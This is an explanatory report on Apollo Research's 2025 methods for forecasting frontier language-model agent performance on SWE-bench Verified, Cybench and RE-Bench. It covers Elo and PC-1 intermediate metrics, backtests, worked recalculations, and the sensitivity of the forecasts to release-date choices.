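# Apollo Research's Methods for Forecasting the Capabilities of Frontier Language-Model Agents

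## What the study forecasts and what it measures

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI models will be able to do before anyone has built them. Forecasters usually extrapolate future models' scores from those of existing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a forecast of this kind for language-model agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time.

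Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well the best agent available at a given date will do on a given benchmark. Their forecasts run to early 2027 and cover three benchmarks, in software development, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The project began in the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Govind Pimpale and Axel Højmark ran all the experiments. The other two authors, Jérémy Scheurer, who had the original idea, and Marius Hobbhahn, both of Apollo, supervised.

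Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model outscores. When they order models by training compute instead of date, a frontier model is one that no model with less compute outscores. A model can be on the frontier for one benchmark and behind it on another. In the data they used to test their methods, Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, is on the frontier for instruction following, with a score of 0.87. It is behind the frontier on competition mathematics, where it scored 0.31 and Qwen2 72B had already reached 0.38 about six weeks earlier. Pimpale and colleagues care about the frontier because it determines what people can automate at a given time, and because new risks are most likely to come from the strongest models.

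### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the paper, describes an agent as a language model plus software that executes tool calls and lets the model work over multiple steps without human intervention. This software, called the scaffold, includes the tools, the prompts and the rules for managing a run.

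A coding task in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses a variable before assigning it a value. A chatbot given only this report can guess at a repair, but an agent can read the code first. The scaffold gives the model the bug report, a copy of SymPy on a Linux machine and a list of tools. In Pimpale and colleagues' own scaffold, these tools are a Bash shell for running commands, a Python shell and a file editor. The model might first write a command that searches the code for `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing its next step (reproduce the crash, edit the function, run the tests). This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

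Elicitation is the effort put into getting the best score from a given model, through better scaffolds and prompts or extra computation such as repeated attempts. It can matter as much as the choice of model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. OpenAI reports a more extreme case on an easier version of the benchmark, where GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Forecasts of model scores therefore need to specify a level of elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues made a low-elicitation forecast for agents using their simple scaffold and a high-elicitation forecast for the best publicly reported agents.

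### The three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems like the `kernS` one. It is a cleaned-up subset of *SWE-bench*, an older benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The codebases average 438,000 lines and the human fixes about 33, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

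The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. After it submits, the benchmark software runs the tests that the original fix made pass, plus older tests that check whether the edit has broken anything. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. This grading was often unfair in the original benchmark, because some tests rejected valid solutions and some issue descriptions left out requirements that the tests checked. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and threw out 68.3% before selecting the 500. Developers estimated that fewer than a tenth of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

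A score of 1 means that the agent solved all 500 tasks, which an agent probably could not do honestly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If the rest of the 500 are sound, an agent that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 0.84. OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their published fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It published these findings a year after Apollo's forecasts.

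*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking skill with 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, the target is a web login with one-time passwords. The task's files reveal the username and password, and a faulty comparison in the code accepts a true/false value in place of the one-time password. The agent has to notice and combine both weaknesses.

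Each Cybench task scores 1 if the agent finds the flag and 0 if it does not, and the overall score is the share of the 40 flags found. The benchmark also has a mode with intermediate questions and partial credit, but the scores in Pimpale and colleagues' data are all multiples of 0.025, or 1/40, which fits only whole flags. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and an agent must solve every task to score 1. In 2024, the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested solved no task that had taken human teams more than 11 minutes, unless they got the intermediate questions as guidance.

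RE-Bench works differently. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* describes it as a suite of seven machine-learning research-engineering environments. An agent gets written instructions for a piece of engineering work and earns a score for how good the result is. On the scale that Pimpale and colleagues use, 1 is the human expert baseline, so it is not full marks, and an agent can go above it. They set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the RE-Bench authors' estimates of the highest achievable score on each task. METR shared scores for eight models, of which the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.51, about half the expert level. (Stanford's own table reduces every run to pass or fail, so its figures are not on this scale.)

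### What goes into a forecast

Each forecast starts from one of two input variables. The simpler is a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the date does not itself affect performance, but they use it as a proxy for better algorithms and growing training compute, which do. Release dates also have the practical advantage of being publicly known.

The other input is training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per model parameter per token (roughly, a word fragment) of training text. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took about the same compute to train, 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ FLOP. But Meta trained the small Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Raw compute overstates how capable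 such a model is. Pimpale and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of scaled compute, which is the least compute that would reach the same predicted loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Scaled compute leaves out later stages of training and the computation a model uses while answering, which is a serious omission for models such as OpenAI's o1 that reason at length before they answer.

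Four of the six methods in the study use a capability metric as an intermediate step between the input and the benchmark score. This metric, either Elo or PC-1, is a single number meant to represent a model's general ability.

#### Elo

Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the process, a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. The ratings summarise the votes in such a way that the gap between two models predicts how often people will prefer one to the other:

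P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. In the study's data, o1 is rated 1335 and Qwen2.5 72B is rated 1258. The gap is 77 points, so people should prefer o1's answer to Qwen's about 61% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−77/400)) ≈ 0.61. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives about 91%.

The name "Elo" is slightly out of date. Chess federations update a player's Elo after each game because players improve or decline, but most language models stay fixed after release. LMSYS, which runs the site, therefore announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the order of the votes and finds the ratings that best fit all of them at once. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the statistical details in *Chatbot Arena*. Both methods use the same curve to link rating gaps to win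 rates.

An Elo rating has no meaning outside the pool of models and voters that produced it. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4, it found the older one 49 points ahead and could not tell whether users preferred it or whether the voters and opponents had changed. Pimpale and colleagues accept that a forecast of a future Elo rating indicates only how far a model will be above today's models. Votes on chat answers may also be a poor guide to how well models perform as agents. GPT-4o mini is rated 1274 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1268, but with the same simple scaffold they solved 8% and 27% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively.

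#### PC-1

PC-1, the first principal component, is calculated from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single axis can capture most of the differences between models. Four models and three benchmarks from the study's data are enough to show the calculation. The benchmarks are IFEval (instruction following), BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge).

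| Model | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro | PC-1 for this small table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.44 |

A model's PC-1 is a weighted sum of its scores, after each column's average has been subtracted from its entries. The weights are chosen to spread the models' sums as far apart as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are about 0.76, 0.45 and 0.47, and PC-1 accounts for about 95% of the variation among the four models. Nearly all the difference between the two small Llama models is on IFEval, but their PC-1 values are well apart because IFEval has the widest spread and therefore gets the largest weight.

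Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way. They found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation. It was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and they interpreted it as general capability. They used three components for their predictions, whereas Pimpale and colleagues use only the first.

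PC-1 stops rising once models reach full marks on every benchmark in the table, a problem that Elo does not have. Calculating PC-1 also requires running all those benchmarks consistently. The two metrics agree fairly well. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, a straight-line fit between them has an R² of 0.74, so one accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other.

### The gap in earlier forecasts

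By early 2025 researchers had several ways to predict benchmark scores. In 2024 David Owen predicted them directly from training compute. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) describes his best-performing approach as an S-shaped curve from log compute to score, with the same parameters for every model family. Using the same parameters makes the approach easy to apply to a model nobody has built yet, but less accurate, because some developers get much better performance than others from the same amount of compute.

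Ruan and colleagues handled those differences by using capability as an intermediate step between compute and performance. In their account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and capability then predicts performance on harder tasks. They also tested the method on agents, setting aside the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and accurately predicting those models' scores from the results of weaker ones. The prediction required GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the method can predict how an existing model will do on a new test but is of little help with a model due in 18 months.

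Maia Polo and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. Their method, Sloth, gives each model family its own efficiency level and assumes that extra parameters and training data help every family in the same way. It can then predict how a larger model in a family will do, but it still needs test results from one model in that family, together with parameter and token counts.

Pimpale and colleagues had two criticisms of this literature. First, most of it predicted a typical model rather than the best one (Sloth, for instance, estimates a median), although Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues had tried to predict frontier scores on two question-answering benchmarks in 2022. Second, companies no longer published training compute for most of their best models, and often didn't publish parameter counts or the size of the training data. Methods that need those numbers work best on open models, which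 are usually not at the frontier. Release dates, however, were public, and so were Arena ratings for almost every frontier model that people could use.

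## The six methods and how they did in backtests

Pimpale and colleagues compare six methods for predicting a benchmark score from either a model's release date or the scaled logarithm of its training compute. Two are one-step methods, which predict the score directly. The other four are two-step methods, which first predict Elo or PC-1 and then predict the score from that.

### From input to score

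Every method is fitted to frontier models, meaning those that set a new best score when models are ordered by date or compute. On IFEval, for example, this rule excludes Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 0.86 two months after Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87.

The one-step methods fit a sigmoid to the frontier models alone:

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Fitting means choosing a and b so that the curve passes as close as possible to the known scores. A sigmoid suits benchmark scores because it stays between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, fastest around 0.5, and flattens out near 1. It fits less well at the bottom, since a model that guesses on a four-choice test such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gets about 0.25 rather than 0. Ruan and colleagues added a parameter to their curve to allow for this, but in most of their experiments the best fit did not use it.

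The two-step methods fit a straight line from the input to the capability metric z, and then a sigmoid from the metric to the score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The line uses only frontier models because it has to follow the best model of each period, and the small, weak models that developers keep releasing would pull it down. The sigmoid uses all models because it relates ability to score, and that relationship should be the same for weak and strong models. Leaving out the weak models would only lose information about the lower part of the curve.

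As a made-up example, suppose the best Elo rating is z = 1200 + 80x, where x is the number of years since January 2024, and the score is y = σ(0.01z − 12). Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives y = σ(0.8x), so the forecast is 0.50 for January 2024 and 0.69 for January 2025. This formula has the same form as in the one-step methods, with a = ec and b = ed + f. An intermediate step therefore does not change the type of curve, only which data determine a and b.

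Two-step forecasts can still help a lot because frontier models are scarce. A one-step forecast can use only the few that have been tested on the benchmark in question. A two-step forecast can also use frontier models that haven't been tested on it to predict the capability metric, as long as they have an Elo rating or a PC-1 value. Pimpale and colleagues say that predicting this metric independently partly makes up for the small sample. They also value having several methods because forecasters can pick one that suits their data.

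Another argument for an intermediate step is that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. Ruan and colleagues found that PC-1 rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a model family, with an R² above 0.9, but that each family has its own line. A capability metric avoids this problem because two models with equal PC-1 should get similar scores, whoever made them.

### Adjusting compute for overtrained models

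The methods that start from compute need a correction for small models trained on very large amounts of text. For a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this rule of thumb to Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Llama 2 70B is close to that ratio, with just under 30 tokens per parameter, but Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900.

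The correction starts from the Chinchilla formula for predicted loss, which *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) states as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and researchers estimate all five constants from training experiments. The forecaster puts a model's N and D into the formula to get the model's predicted loss. Many other combinations of N and D would give the same loss, and the forecaster finds the one that needs the least compute, with compute given by the usual estimate of 6ND operations. The logarithm of that minimum is the scaled log-FLOP.

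With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 after re-examining the Chinchilla results (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the model that matches Llama 3 8B's predicted loss with the least training compute has about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Training it would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, against the 7 × 10²³ that Llama 3 8B took. Llama 2 70B stays at about 8 × 10²³, so the correction puts the two Llama models a factor of six apart, although their raw compute is nearly equal.

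The formula includes the number of tokens but not the quality of the text, so it doesn't reflect any advantage a developer gets from better data.

### The backtest

A backtest fits a method on older models and checks its predictions against newer ones whose scores are already known. Pimpale and colleagues took their scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For this leaderboard, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran the same tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The paper's table lists 51 models, 38 of them with complete data. The six benchmarks are IFEval, BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning). All six consist of questions or short instructions that a model answers in a single response.

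Apollo Research divided the 38 models into four groups by release date and tested each method in three rounds. In the first round, they fitted the method on the oldest group and predicted the scores of the second. In the next round, they fitted it on the first two groups and predicted the third, and in the last, they fitted it on the first three and predicted the newest. The training data grows each round, as it would for a forecaster who updates a forecast when new models come out.

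The paper measures error by root mean squared error (RMSE). An RMSE of 0.10 means that predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points, although large misses count disproportionately because the errors are squared.

One set of results covers the sigmoid alone. Its input is each test model's actual PC-1, Elo rating, compute or release date, so none of the error comes from a fitted line.

| What the sigmoid starts from | RMSE |
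|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Scaled log-FLOP | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Both capability metrics, PC-1 and Elo, predict scores better than compute does. Release date is the worst predictor, as expected when the test includes models behind the frontier, because a model's date reveals little about its quality if the model might be small. PC-1 has some advantage because it comes from the same leaderboard as the scores it predicts. Elo is impressively close to it in accuracy, given that Elo ratings come from people voting on chat answers.

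The more relevant results for forecasting are for the full path from input to score, on frontier models only:

| Input | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled log-FLOP | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The intermediate step reduces the error in three of the four comparisons. Going through PC-1 cuts it by about a third when the input is release date and by about an eighth when the input is compute. Going through Elo cuts it by about a quarter for release date but raises it by two thirds for compute, and compute→Elo is the worst of the six methods by a wide margin.

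The problem there must be mostly in the line from compute to Elo, because the sigmoid from Elo to scores works well when given real ratings. One plausible cause is that voters reward the later stages of training, which make a raw model pleasant to chat with, and scaled compute doesn't include those stages. An outlier in the study's data, the early open model Dolly v2 12B, may have made things worse. Its rating of 822 is more than 400 points below that of the best model in the backtest, and with so few frontier models, one such point could change the slope of the line.

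Release date predicts clearly better than compute in the methods that use PC-1 or Elo as an intermediate step. In the one-step methods, compute is ahead by 0.006, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. These results don't prove that release date is the better predictor in general. The compute figures depend on a correction that may be wrong for some models, and the backtests only require the trend over release dates to stay linear for a few months at a time.

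### Why the agent forecasts use Elo

Release date→PC-1 had the lowest error, at 0.082, but the forecasts for agents use release date→Elo, whose error was 0.095. This is partly because PC-1 requires consistent results, which the Hugging Face leaderboard provided for open models, while the models at the frontier of agent performance are largely closed. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, so it no longer supplies results for new models.

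Models have also come close to full marks on some of the benchmarks behind PC-1. *Qwen2.5-72B*, the research group Epoch AI's results page for that model, lists the best score of any model as 98% on the hardest MATH problems and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. A PC-1 that relied on these tests could hardly distinguish between the top models of 2026.

Elo avoids both problems, since the public votes and the ratings have no ceiling. The ratings also have no natural level, so LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) sets one by fixing Mixtral 8x7B at 1114, according to its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Mixtral 8x7B has the same rating in the study's data.

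The arbitrary level of the ratings doesn't affect the forecasts. If LMArena added 100 points to every rating, the fitted values of d and f would change to compensate. But a change in the gaps between ratings would distort the forecasts if the models had stayed the same. After LMArena introduced an interface that let people vote several times in one conversation, it found that counting the later votes lowered the ratings of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster who combines old and new ratings could mistake such a shift for progress.

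### How far the backtest can be trusted

The frontier results rest on very little data. Groups average nine or ten models, only some of which are on the frontier for a given benchmark. Three rounds and six benchmarks make 18 sets of predictions, but these are far from independent because the same strong models appear on several benchmarks. One or two models could easily explain a gap like the one between 0.095 and 0.082. The gap between 0.095 and 0.197 is less likely to be due to chance, though an outlier could explain a good part of it.

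The test periods are also short, some only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods. Their agent forecasts look about two years ahead, and a small error in a trend line's slope produces a much larger forecast error over 24 months than over two. Short periods also make a low error easier to achieve. If the best score on a benchmark barely moves in two months, predicting no change will work well, so a fair test compares each method's error with the error from that prediction rather than with zero.

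The backtest is also limited to models with Elo ratings of 1259 or lower. Even GPT-4o mini, a weak agent, is rated higher than that, and o1 is 76 points above it. The backtest therefore cannot show whether the link between Elo and benchmark scores holds for the models that matter most in the agent forecasts.

None of the six benchmarks involves an agent, either. Answering a science question is different enough from repairing a large codebase over dozens of steps that a method could predict performance on one but not the other. Ruan and colleagues provide some evidence that the methods could carry over to agents, since they predicted the agent scores of strong models from ordinary benchmarks. But their predictions relied heavily on programming ability, which they measured with a coding test called HumanEval, and the leaderboard behind this backtest has no coding test. Good results for PC-1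 here are therefore weak evidence that the same PC-1 would predict agent performance.

### Faulty mathematics scores

Some of the scores in the backtest were wrong. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest open models of 2024, has a MATH score of 0.01 in the study's data. Epoch AI gives it 63% on problems of the same difficulty level.

The leaderboard's answer checker caused the discrepancy. It looked for a fixed sentence at the end of each solution and marked the answer wrong if the model had used other words, even when the mathematics was right. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* (October 2024), a leaderboard user, ChuckMcSneed, asked about the low score, and the leaderboard team confirmed that the format had caused it. The team initially defended the rule, arguing that a capable model should be able to copy the format of the examples in its prompt. That is reasonable to test, but it is a different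 skill from mathematics, and a model can lose it while getting better at everything else.

Llama 3.1 had the same problem. Replying to another user, SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the team wrote that the Llama 3.1 chat models got zero for most answers because they did not follow the format. The 0.31 for Llama 3.1 70B is therefore probably too low, and the model may rank behind Qwen2 72B on the mathematics frontier only because of the formatting problem. Qwen2's score of 0.38 looks accurate, since Epoch AI lists 39% for what is evidently the same model.

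Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the checker and re-scored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average, but those for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The new scores came out on 14 February 2025, ten days before Apollo announced its forecasts, but the study used the old ones, as its score of 0.01 for Qwen2.5 72B shows.

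A few such errors can matter in a data set this small. Suppose a method predicts 0.50 for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH, which is not far from its real ability. The recorded score is 0.01, so this counts as a miss of 0.49. In a test group of ten models, that miss gives an RMSE of about 0.15 on MATH even if the other nine predictions are perfect. The errors can also distort the frontier results, because a strong model with a false low score drops off the frontier, and the backtest then compares the predictions with a frontier that is too low. Only one of the six benchmarks has this fault, and it may have affected all the methods about equally. But the better methods are close enough that their order could change if someone repeated the backtest with the corrected scores.

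The paper's abstract calls the release date→Elo method "validated", while Apollo Research's summary calls it "competitive". The evidence supports "competitive", since the method came second of six and clearly beat both one-step methods at predicting how open models would answer questions a few months later. Validating it for its actual use would require testing it on agents, with closed frontier models, over a year or more.

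## How the agent forecasts were made

Pimpale and colleagues used the release date→Elo method for all their agent forecasts because release dates and Elo scores are public for almost every frontier model. A forecaster starting now could instead use Epoch AI's general capability score, which combines many benchmarks and corrects for lucky guesses and known error rates.

Apollo Research looked for benchmarks that test economically valuable skills and require repeated interaction with an environment. It also wanted the problems to be hard to solve but easy to check, and the benchmarks to be popular enough to allow comparison with other people's agents.

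### The data and the scaffold

Apollo Research ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, using its own simple scaffold. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. If the conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages, except for the instructions, so an agent could lose what it had read early in a run. Each agent got only one attempt at each task and no detailed advice about the benchmark.

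These limits probably lowered the scores. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an equally minimal scaffold: a prompt, a Bash tool and a file editor. The model scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 33% in Apollo's runs, so scores can differ a lot even between simple scaffolds. Anthropic let the model continue until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context, and some tasks took more than 100 turns. The message cap may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic also put a lot of work into the tools and their descriptions.

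Pimpale and colleagues relied on METR's scores for RE-Bench. They didn't know the details of METR's scaffold, but METR had said that it put little effort into elicitation, so they made only a low-elicitation forecast for this benchmark.

### Why there are two forecasts

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with the best public scaffold as with Apollo's. The top scaffolds often have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again after a failure. Many also use more computation on each problem. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, used this approach to solve 57.4% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the lab used its selection method to choose among the edits of several leading agents, the combination scored 66.2%, more than any of those agents alone.

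Every score in the low-elicitation forecast comes from the same scaffold, so a difference between two scores must come from the models or from chance. The high-elicitation forecast is closer to what people can do with the best agents, but almost every public result comes from a different scaffold.

The high-elicitation fit includes results from Apollo's own scaffold as well as those from the best agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has scores of both 33% and 62% at the same Elo rating. The fitted curve passes between these scores, so it falls below the best public agents of the time.

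The mixture can have the opposite effect on forecasts further ahead. Teams competing on a leaderboard mostly build on strong models, so the weak models presumably have only their simple-scaffold scores. The curve is then steeper, because part of the rise from weak to strong models comes from more elaborate scaffolds. Extending the curve into 2026 assumes that scaffolds will keep improving along with the models.

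### A worked example

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified is simple enough to recalculate from the paper's table of models, dates, ratings and scores. The fits below are a recalculation of this kind and not figures quoted from the paper. Seven models are on the Elo frontier:

| Model | Release date in the data | Elo | Elo on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2022 | 1106 | 1109 |
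| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 1256 | 1235 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 1268 | 1283 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1274 | 1288 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1285 | 1293 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1306 | 1301 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1335 | 1321 |

With x as the number of years since 1 January 2024, the best straight line is approximately:

Elo = 1247 + 77x

It rises by 77 points a year and reaches about 1,400 on 1 January 2026. The next step is the sigmoid from Elo to score, fitted to the 14 models in the data that have an Elo rating:

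score = σ(−1.67 + 1.30 × (Elo − 1260)/100)

For a rating of 1,400, the expression in brackets is −1.67 + 1.30 × 1.40 = 0.15, and σ(0.15) is 0.54. This matches the published forecast of 54%.

The expression in brackets is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Elo rises by 77 points a year, and each 100 points add 1.30 to the log-odds, so the log-odds grow by almost exactly 1 a year. They take about two more years to rise from 0.15 to 2.2, which puts the 90% forecast around January 2028, again in agreement with the paper.

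Both results are far outside the data. The highest-rated model, o1, is at 33% on this curve, so the curve's whole upper half depends on the assumption that scores follow a sigmoid.

### How fragile the forecast is

Five of the seven frontier models came out within six months of each other, so the slope of the line depends heavily on the two older ones, above all GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its release date in the data is March 2022, but the version in the table is gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which OpenAI announced on 25 January 2024 in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). With that date, it comes after GPT-4 Turbo and is no longer a frontier model. The line through the other six models rises by 67 points a year, and the forecast for January 2026 falls from 54% to 49%.

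The date for GPT-4 Turbo has the same problem. OpenAI launched a preview of the model in November 2023, but the version in the table came out on 9 April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024). Correcting both dates makes GPT-3.5 Turbo the oldest model in the data, which puts it back on the frontier, with a date now less than a year before o1's. The line becomes more than twice as steep, and the forecast rises to about 90%.

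The 90% forecast is also doubtful, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a cheap model, far from the best available in early 2024, and counts as frontier only because the original GPT-4 of March 2023 isn't among the rated models. Dating a model by the first release in its series is also defensible, although it treats later improvements as if they had existed at the earlier date. Changing the dates of two old models can move the forecast from 49% to 90%, so the method doesn't have enough data to support a precise forecast.

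The pace of progress may also have changed. The ratings of the five models from June to December 2024 rose by about 140 points a year, nearly twice the slope of the full line. If that trend continued, the score in January 2026 would be nearly 80%. Six months is a very short period to extrapolate from, but the full line, which includes one distant point from 2022, isn't obviously a better guide.

The second step adds its own error, because models with the same Elo rating can perform very differently as agents. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have ratings of 1285 and 1284, but they scored 20.6% and 33.1% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o is almost exactly on the curve. Measured in log-odds, the top-rated model of January 2026 would score about 70% if it were as far above the curve as this Claude model, and about 30% if it were as far below it as GPT-4o mini.

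This also means the low-elicitation forecast isn't strictly a forecast of the best agent. Its sigmoid gives the typical score for a model with a given rating, and only the Elo line follows the frontier. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated 22 points below o1-mini, released the month before, so it isn't on that frontier and its strength as an agent doesn't raise the line. The best agent at any time may well use a model that is slightly behind in chat ratings but unusually good at agent tasks, and the forecast will tend to be too low for such an agent.

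### The projections

All the projections come from the same two-step method. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the human expert baseline of 1.0.

| Benchmark and elicitation | January 2026 | Threshold | Threshold reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
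| Cybench, low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The paper's abstract and results and Apollo Research's summary all give 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%, figures that may be left over from an earlier draft.

In this forecast, agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified 22 months earlier with high elicitation, so a better scaffold has the same effect as almost two years of progress in models. However, agents may be unable to reach 90% legitimately, because OpenAI later found flawed tasks in the benchmark.

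High elicitation makes less difference on Cybench, where it brings the forecast date forward by only six months. Apollo Research attributes this to the little work that had gone into Cybench scaffolds, and the public scores support that explanation. The best result Zhang and colleagues published for agents working without intermediate questions was 17.5%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is in the same range as the 15–20% Apollo got with its own simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench is therefore a poor guide to what a determined team could achieve.

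The Cybench projections seem to show the steepening that comes from mixing scaffolds. Between January 2026 and the date each forecast reaches 90%, the log-odds grow by about 1.4 a year in the low-elicitation forecast and about 1.6 in the high-elicitation forecast.

### Where the intervals come from

Pimpale and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data. They created 10,000 samples by drawing data points at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so some models could appear several times in a sample and others not at all. They fitted the forecast again to each sample and recorded the date when the score crossed the threshold. A 95% interval leaves out the earliest 2.5% and the latest 2.5% of these dates.

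The intervals extend much further after the central forecast than before it. For SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the interval starts five months before the central forecast and ends 18 months after it. An uncertain slope would produce this asymmetry, because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the slope. Doubling the slope cuts a two-year wait to one year, while halving it extends the wait to four years. RE-Bench has the widest interval, almost eight years, because its forecast rests on eight models and the best of them scored only 0.51.

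The bootstrap captures some of the sensitivity to individual models, since any given model is missing from roughly a third of the samples. But every sample that includes GPT-3.5 Turbo dates it to March 2022, so resampling can't reveal an error in that date. It also doesn't test the assumptions that Elo rises linearly and that scores follow a sigmoid, because all 10,000 fits make both assumptions.

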